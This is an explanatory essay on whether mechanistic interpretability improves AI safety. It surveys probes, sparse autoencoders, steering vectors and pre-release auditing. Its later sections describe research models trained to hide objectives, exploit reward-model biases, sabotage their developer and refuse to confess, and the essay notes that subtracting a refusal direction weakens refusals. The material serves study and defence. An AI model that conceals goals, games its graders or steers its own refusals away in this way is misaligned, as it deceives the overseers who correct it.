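# Does understanding a model's mechanisms make it safer?

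## What it means to look inside a model, and what counts as making it safer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal representations and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Engineers who build a large language model design the procedure that trains it, but they don't write the rules it ends up following, and mostly nobody knows what those rules are. Researchers in this field try to find out by examining the numbers inside a trained model and changing some of them to see what happens. Many do this because they expect the knowledge to help make AI systems safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and calls that assumption "largely untested".

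A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combined, they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not match the computation they had traced.

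Even if the finding is entirely correct, we can't tell from the trace alone what anyone should do about it. The sum was right, so there is no error to fix. Someone whose safeguards depend on reading a model's account of its own reasoning might take the finding as a warning. Someone else might try to train the model to describe its arithmetic accurately, and a third person might consider it just an interesting fact about neural networks.

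### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, at every layer of the network, it computes a long list of numbers. These are its activations, and the letter h will stand for one such list. Activations are different from weights: the weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the running list and adds to it:

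new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information held at each token. Both add their output to the token's list of numbers, so the list at any layer is the token's initial encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added. This is a large part of why researchers can analyze these models at all, since they can ask how much each component contributed to the sum.

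Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly look for features instead. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. This is still a hypothesis, and there is some evidence that neurons can end up with mixed meanings even when there are enough of them for every concept. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a suspicion of being tested. Researchers usually assume that this pattern is a direction, a list of numbers d of the same length as h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing gives d·h, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The assumption that features are directions works well for many concepts and badly for others, some of which seem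 to lie along curves or surfaces. Barez and colleagues define features more strictly than is common, counting a pattern as a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing it affects the model's behaviour.

How does one find such directions without knowing in advance what to look for? The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up learned directions, one for each non-zero entry of z. Training minimises

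‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the SAE rebuild each activation h from a few items in a large dictionary. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of entries at once, none of which would need to mean anything. Penalising the number of non-zero entries would be more natural, but a count changes in jumps, which leaves training no slope to follow. The penalty also shrinks entries even when their features are clearly present. Some later versions drop it and keep only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

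That formula doesn't include meaning. A person or another language model adds the labels afterwards by reading the passages that activate an entry and guessing what they have in common. The label "deception feature" is therefore a hypothesis about a dictionary entry, and a different dictionary might have divided the same activations differently.

A circuit is a set of features, or of larger components such as attention heads, connected into a computation. The standard illustration also comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They traced the computation in a replacement model, an approximate copy of the original built from 30 million easier-to-read features. They found a memorised shortcut to the answer and a two-step path, in which Dallas features activate Texas features,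 which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. This was still only a guess about the original model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to Sacramento.

That is good evidence, about as clean as this field gets, but it comes from a selected success. The same researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

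### Reading information out, and showing that the model uses it

Two simpler tools do much of the practical work. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. In its linear form it is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, say true and false statements, and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions match the labels.

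A steering vector goes the other way. It is a direction v that someone adds to the activations, or subtracts from them, to change what the model does:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtract the average over examples of its opposite. For example, the average over prompts that a model refuses, minus the average over prompts that it answers, gives a direction that can make the model refuse more or less.

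A probe reads information from a model's activations and a steering vector changes those activations, but people often treat success at one as success at the other. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. The information could be left over from an earlier step, or the probe could have picked up something that merely correlates with the property. A standard check for overly flexible probes is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. This check detects a probe that can learn anything, but not one that has correctly found information that later steps in the model don't use.

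How accurately a probe reads information at some location in a model doesn't reliably show whether that location affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects, and compares probing with patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but patching those parts didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes could recover little about the count there, so a poor probe score isn't a reason to dismiss a location.

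*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a related test of the features a probe relies on. The researchers used an SAE to break activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or features chosen at random. Much of what a probe relies on may therefore have no effect on the model's output.

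Interventions can also mislead. Pushing hard enough along v may alter several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a route the model never normally uses. If someone deletes a feature and nothing changes, the feature might have been unnecessary, or the model might hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the behaviour.

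Whether it matters that a pattern inside a model causes a behaviour depends on how the pattern will be used. If it reliably appears when the model is about to do something harmful, an operator can use it as an alarm without knowing whether it is a cause, although the correlation may hold in the training examples and fail elsewhere. Removing a behaviour requires more, because deleting a copy of the information that the model doesn't use has no effect. Barez and colleagues support using probes for early detection, but they list judging a model's overall safety from probe results among the improper uses.

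### How the field got here

People were looking for concepts inside neural networks in the 1980s, long before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" caught on and mostly without safety in mind. The current line of work dates from around 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) argued from image-recognition networks that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. From late 2021 researchers extended this work to language models. An early result was the induction head circuit, a pair of attention heads that helps a model pick up patterns from its own prompt. Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose mathematics goes back to 1990s research on vision and signal processing, and by mid-2024 they were using them to extract millions of features from models with billions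 of parameters. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that trains one model to turn an activation into a text description and another to turn the description back into an activation. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of SAE features, though they sometimes include invented details.

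Interpretability teams have also changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of fully decomposing models to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Teams that choose projects this way need some idea of what counts as success.

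### What a safety gain is

Here is a definition that is strict enough to be useful. A safety gain is a change in a model, a safeguard or a decision that lowers expected harm, compared with what people would have done anyway. Expected harm means each possible harm weighted by its probability, so

safety gain = expected harm without the finding − expected harm with it

How much an interpretability method improves safety depends mostly on how it compares with a baseline, the simplest rival method. Suppose a company builds a probe that catches 90 out of 100 dangerous requests. If a simple filter that only reads the text would have caught the same 90, the probe has not improved safety, even if its builders learned a lot from it. If the probe catches five requests that the filter misses, the gain is those five minus any harm from the probe's extra false alarms. If nobody acts on the alarms, there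 is no gain. Many arguments about interpretability are about the baseline.

Looking inside a model can also reduce safety. A developer can use the refusal direction to make a model refuse more reliably, but anyone with access to the activations can subtract it to make the model refuse less. A reassuring but false finding could also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

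Nobody can measure this difference directly for the worst harms, because those harms haven't happened. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for what they care about. How well a proxy does this has to be judged separately for each task.

A scientific gain only requires that someone learn something true about how a model works. Barez and colleagues defend this as a goal in its own right, partly out of curiosity and partly because a model trained on chess, for example, may have found strategies its developers never thought of. Such gains are worthwhile, but they are different from making a model safer. The Dallas circuit, for instance, is a scientific gain that has not by itself made any model safer.

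In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count researchers as understanding a network's decision-making only if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition makes understanding useful more or less by construction. But it leaves open whether understanding makes a model safer, because the practical goals include better network design, and a better-designed network could just as well be more capable and more dangerous.

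Whether a finding is true, whether it is useful, and whether it changed a decision are separate questions. A true finding can be useless, and a method can beat every baseline on a test without ever influencing what a company does. People can also base a decision on a finding that later turns out to be wrong.

Knowledge of a model's internals might lower expected harm in five main ways. Each has its own theory of impact, an account of the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce risk.

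- In auditing, investigators search a model's internals, often before release, for unwanted goals or behaviours that its answers don't give away.
- In editing, which here includes steering, engineers find where a behaviour or a piece of knowledge sits and change the weights or activations there.
- In monitoring, a safeguard reads the activations while people are using the model and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.
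- In shaping training, developers use internal readings to adjust the data or the training signal, so that a bad trait never forms or doesn't survive.
- The most ambitious route is to understand a model well enough to show that no hidden danger remains, which ordinary testing can't do, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability but can't prove that there isn't one.

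## The steps from a true explanation to a safer model

Suppose a team reports that it has found the mechanism behind a model's habit of deceiving its users. For this to make anyone safer, six things have to hold:

1. The explanation is true of the mechanism.
2. It covers what matters, including the parts that are awkward to study.
3. It holds on inputs the team never tried, and on later versions of the model.
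4. Someone can act on it.
5. The action beats the best black-box baseline, the best rival method that doesn't use the model's internals.
6. The improvement survives further training.

Some uses depend less on certain steps. An alarm, for instance, can work without the first. But most safety claims require several steps to hold at once. If each of the six had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26%.

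### How each step can fail

Careful researchers have misunderstood even very small networks. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining moves such as reorderings of a few cards, and proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that incorporates both. Barez and colleagues conclude from this sequence that a mechanistic finding is the best explanation the current evidence supports, and may not be the final one. A tool built on the 2023 account might have passed every test its builders ran, leaving them no reason to doubt the account until the tool got a case wrong.

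Every statement in a report can be correct even though the team examined too little of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Suppose there was a 10% chance of such a circuit beforehand, it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would always detect it in the part it examined. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 7.2%. Real teams are worse off, because nobody knows how to measure the share of a model's computation they have examined. The survey recommends narrower wording, such as saying that a team found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

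Steering vectors can fail on new inputs. A vector built from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, although some studies have found better generalisation. One that reduces toxic language on a standard benchmark might have little effect on new slang or in another language. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that stops working doesn't raise an error, so the operator may not notice. They also want regulators to recheck old analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes the model.

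A medical experiment shows how hard it can be to act on a finding. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model's replies flagged 65 of those, or 45%. When a probe on the model's activations was given one hazardous and one harmless case at random, it scored the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the hazards, and the researchers tried to get the model to use it. Their best steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged. Clamping 20 hazard-related SAE features changed no outcomes.

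The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained certain keywords, but the model often recommended urgent action in different words. A better keyword parser raises the model's own detection rate from 45% to 73%, which suggests that the model had detected about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. The SAE was also poor. It used 1,455 features per token on average, about ten times the upper end of the usual range, and clamping random features changed nothing either. Basu and colleagues suggest that the probe could still be useful as a separate monitor that sends worrying cases to a person.

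A clinic would still want to know whether that monitor beats a classifier that reads only the patient's message. Interpretability methods have done badly in similar comparisons. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. A steering vector can represent the right concept and push the model in the right direction but still be less effective than a sentence in the prompt.

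Finally, further training can undo a safety fix. Pruning the neurons linked to a dangerous subject may stop a model from discussing it, but Barez and colleagues report that such methods often suppress the knowledge without removing it, so the model can relearn it. Some methods that don't look inside the model are harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on such text.

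### Testing an explanation

Researchers rarely check these steps the same way. Barez and colleagues complain that different methods use incompatible measures, and that papers often report hand-picked successes or omit simple baselines. They propose evaluating every claim on five dimensions.

An attribution method is faithful if the importance it assigns to each component matches the effect of intervening on that component. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, measured for instance by the share of prompts on which the identified components make a noticeable difference. To check stability, researchers repeat the analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts.

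Causal validity has three parts. Call the identified components S. Researchers switch S off by replacing its activations with reference values, then do the reverse and switch off everything else:

necessity = 1 − (score without S ÷ original score)

sufficiency = score with only S ÷ original score

If a model scores 90% on a task, 18% without S and 63% with only S, then necessity is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.7. The third part, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If switching off S lowers the target score by 40 points and two unrelated skills by 30 points each, specificity is 0.4. An engineer who removed S to eliminate the target behaviour would also do a lot of damage to the two unrelated skills.

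The last dimension, human interpretability, comes closest to usefulness. One of its measures is how much more likely people are to fix a model's error when they have the explanation.

An explanation could score well on all five dimensions without making anyone safer. The measure for fixing errors compares having the explanation with having none, but the real alternative might be an hour of ordinary testing. The recommended procedure includes baselines, but those it lists, such as random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, all use the model's internals too. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks lack theoretical grounding and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies.

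### When a finding changes a decision

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This is close to a standard idea in decision theory, that information has value for a decision only if it could change what you do.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, in whatever units the developer uses, and holding back any model, flawed or not, causes a loss of 5. Without further information, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so the developer holds it back and loses 5. Releasing would be better only if the chance of a flaw were below 5%.

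Now add an audit with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, here meaning that it flags 80% of flawed models and clears 90% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are flawed, and the audit flags 80 of these and clears 20. Of the 900 sound models it flags 90 and clears 810. A cleared model therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being flawed, or 2.4%, and the developer releases it. The 170 flagged models stay back. The expected cost per model is

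(170 × 5 + 20 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 2.85

which is 2.15 less than before. The developer should pay up to that much for the audit.

With a sensitivity of only 40%, the audit clears 60 of the 100 flawed models, and a cleared model still has a 6.9% chance of being flawed. A flagged model has a 31% chance. Both are above the developer's 5% limit, so the developer holds back the model either way. The audit moves the estimate from 10% to either 6.9% or 31%, but it doesn't change the decision. With a 5% limit, the audit is useful only if its sensitivity is above roughly 57%.

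The weak 40% audit could still help a different developer, one whose ordinary testing had already brought the risk down to 4%. Without the audit, that developer would release the model, at an expected loss of 4. A flag from the audit would raise the estimated risk to about 14% and stop the release, so using the audit would reduce the expected loss to 2.96.

Whether an audit makes the world safer depends a lot on what the developer would have done without it. Without an audit, the developer who starts at 10% holds everything back and never releases a flawed model, so the good audit can't prevent any disasters. It saves money by letting sound models out, but some flawed ones also slip through, with an expected loss of 2. The developer who starts at 4% would have released anyway, so the audit does prevent harm in that case.

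A developer can also be wrong about how good the audit is. If the developer believes the sensitivity is 80% when it is 40%, it will release every cleared model, and the expected loss will rise to 6.65, which is worse than with no audit.

### The dispute over theories of impact

Auditing models before release is one of many ways people have hoped interpretability would reduce risk. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected about 20 of them while working at Anthropic. Interpretability might show why a model gives misaligned answers, and so speed up other alignment research. It might reveal deception, help to predict what future systems will do, give regulators something to enforce, or persuade sceptics by finding a real example of a feared problem. Rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's models. A small discussion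 group rated speeding up other research highest, auditing for deception second and trust between rivals last, though Nanda told readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment under Nanda's list that an audit wouldn't change the outcome. Shah argued that a model that is fine would have been fine without the audit, and that if the model is deadly, the developer holds it back but someone else destroys the world with a different one. In the example above, this means that holding the model back doesn't avoid the loss of 100. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where it might get rid of the deception. A year later, Shah added that the comment had undersold auditing, since rivals who know that a developer audits thoroughly may feel less need to race. Another commenter thought audits would help only developers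 who could understand and fix the flaws they found, because training a second model in the same way would probably produce the same flaw.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argues much more broadly that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. To study deception, for example, researchers could prompt models in clever ways, build test models that deceive, or read a model's written reasoning. Charbel-Raphaël also rejects the plan of making models safe by cataloguing all their features.

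Another complaint is that interpretability explains things after the fact. Researchers noticed grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, and only then looked inside to find out why. Charbel-Raphaël says the same of induction heads, which continue patterns from the prompt. Researchers could see the sudden improvement by tracking the model's errors during training and asking it to copy random sequences. They learned from the circuit what had appeared inside the model at the same time. Such explanations can still be valuable, as they are after a plane crash, but they don't support the hope that interpretability will reveal in advance what the next model can do.

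The post's author also thought far too many people were working on interpretability. At the end of one AI safety training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on it.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. That is a fair point about basic research, but it applies equally to research that led nowhere, so it doesn't help decide how much interpretability to fund. Ngo did agree that junior researchers were probably doing too much of it. Shah defended the work as a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment methods could build on, and favoured testing it on practical tasks because people who have misunderstood a model will tend to fail at them. Abram Demski thought much of the critique showed only that existing work was unimpressive,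 which researchers could fix by doing better work. Ryan Greenblatt, who was closer to the critic, thought that understanding models from the bottom up, circuit by circuit, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful and was nowhere near that. Greenblatt saw a clearer path to usefulness for methods that start from high-level properties. Nanda later sided largely with Ngo and Shah.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to three general reasons for pessimism. The first, from cryptography, is that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no inspection would find it. The paper's reply is that trained networks are not arbitrary programs. Engineers verify the behaviour of some real programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, even though nobody can do so for every possible program.

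Checking a model for deception may not require the work of understanding everything in it. Engineers can check whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the small-scale details affect the large-scale behaviour only through a few well-understood quantities such as strain and heat. The small-scale details of neural networks might also affect their large-scale behaviour through only a few quantities. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a few such behaviours are active at each token, checking for it could take little effort.

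The third worry is that dangerous AI will arrive before the research is done. The author sympathises most with this worry, and replies only that the field already has many ways of probing models and may be closer to its goal than sceptics think.

The author keeps these replies modest, calling them "plausible myths" and rating none of them as more than 50% likely. They are enough to answer someone who thinks interpretability can't work, but not someone who thinks other methods work better, a question the author explicitly sets aside. Only head-to-head tests can settle that question, and researchers will have to repeat them as both kinds of method improve.

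Charbel-Raphaël reviewed the post around January 2025 and partly changed position. Sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and so had simple probes that detected "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until they meet a trigger. Charbel-Raphaël no longer claimed that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach, only that auditing without it was much simpler. Charbel-Raphaël also conceded that the post had been too dismissive of scientific understanding, and mostly withdrew the worry that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish.

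Charbel-Raphaël kept the central claim, but with less confidence. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than classical ones at a practical goal on a realistic task. The same review mentions a possible counterexample from a group called Sieve, which reported that SAE-based steering beat other methods at a commercial task with prompts of over 10,000 tokens, a length at which models tended to ignore written instructions. One promising case doesn't overturn the general pattern, but it suggests that exceptions may be found where prompting is known to fail.

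Barez and colleagues conclude their survey by arguing that interpretability should be one layer of protection among several. In the near term, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain "indispensable" for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, such as those of the sleeper agents. "Indispensable" seems too strong for the evidence. Researchers had deliberately planted the sleeper agents' behaviour, and Charbel-Raphaël, though impressed, asked whether the probes would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. The survey also reports that prompting often beats white-box steering, and that a tool that describes activations in words gave no clear benefit to AI agents investigating other models. They also accept that better training could remove many of the failures that now require examining a model's internals.

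Even with better tools, someone who understands exactly how a model refuses requests still has to decide which requests it should refuse. Barez and colleagues want anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to estimate first how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources. That estimate would currently be mostly guesswork, which is a good reason to agree with them that the field's most pressing problems are its evaluation methods and its lack of safety benchmarks.

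## Auditing test models with planted flaws

If an auditor searches a real model and finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the search may have been poor, and usually no one can tell which. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. Since the researchers know, they can count how often each method finds the flaw and compare methods on the same models. They call these test models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

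A developer deciding whether to release a model needs such counts. In the earlier example, an audit was useful to a cautious developer only if it flagged more than about 57% of flawed models, and estimating that percentage requires models known to be flawed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release methods this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 57% of flawed models would catch three out of three about 19% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which presumably made them easier to catch.

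### A model that exploits its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) is probably the best-known test with a flaw that the model had learned to conceal. The target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. Reward models score answers during training in place of human raters, and their scores can be systematically biased.

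Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted the objective in two stages. The researchers first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about a made-up academic paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were innocuous, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its replies to users and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits have a common cause, so noticing individual habits, such as adding chocolate to unlikely recipes, isn't enough.

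*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played this game found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques in the game and says that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

It is hard to separate the SAE's contribution from that of the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the data. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could find the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the fake paper. The useful SAE may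 therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for passages that revealed the objective.

A developer who has the training data can search it directly. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data behind a real flaw might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. An auditor would then need a way to find the flaw by examining the model itself.

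### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an attempt at this. Its two models both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h, which takes the place of a word in a fixed prompt requesting a description, and writes a short text z. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training makes the average of

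‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, over activations from a large body of text.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser affects the error only through its choice of words, and one word can't be gradually adjusted into another, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation and gave higher rewards to descriptions with lower reconstruction error.

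This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They asked Opus what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so the verbaliser learned from one model's guesses about another's processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

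They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the NLA ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

This score is around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

The two models might develop a private code, in which what the reconstructor gets from the text has little to do with its visible meaning. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

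### Invented details

The descriptions can still be wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA generated the false claim that the text mentioned a specific source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. NLAs produce such false claims, usually called confabulations, at a substantial rate, and further training doesn't reduce the rate much.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some patterns that help identify these errors. Claims about the general theme of a passage are more often true than claims about names or quotations. True claims are also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. Users look for repeated themes, check factual claims against the original text and try to confirm anything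 important by another method.

These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They might not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are mostly what auditors care about. For instance, a bias that the verbaliser picked up in its warm start could recur at many tokens and look reliable. Claims about reasoning are also hard to refute. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study of the method, gives the example of an NLA that describes dogs while the model is reading a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the study does not call it false because the model's computation might have involved dogs.

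### The hidden objective again

An NLA can help an auditor even if it is sometimes wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model from the 2025 game. Their auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, chosen because it had no information about the original experiment. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. They trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't include the documents about the fake paper. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the target had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

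Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had an NLA, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

If runs were inexpensive and independent, a developer could partly make up for a success rate of 12% to 15% by repeating the audit. Ten runs would have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with at most 26% without an NLA. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the developer would need some way to identify a correct one.

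The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining text, the large collection used in the first stage of training. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. They did better than the agents with access to all the data, which seemed to assume that the problem had entered in the later stages and spent most of their time looking there. The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

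The result is promising, but the set-up favoured the NLA in some ways. The researchers trained it at a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training NLAs at several would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The researchers also changed the marking scheme from earlier work to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable because the old scheme undervalued such evidence, but it probably raised the NLA's score. The NLA helped agents connect habits to their cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the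 individual habits.

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously, but it has also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Tools in the hands of an investigating agent

Testing on one flawed model can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. These include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One version of this training only had the models imitate replies with the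 confessions removed. The other also penalised the original confessions, which made the models less likely to confess.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools didn't look inside the model. In one, a helper model writes up to 100 varied document openings, and the target continues each as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having the target write the user's side of the conversation gave 53.2%, and forcing its replies to begin with chosen words gave 51.6%. The gains came from the helper, since the same three techniques did no better than chat without it.

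White-box tools helped on some targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received only the milder training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

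Results for individual behaviours sometimes differed considerably from the averages. For one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, in 8 with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the black-box tools found it in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the target write user messages, in which the made-up users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic, revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

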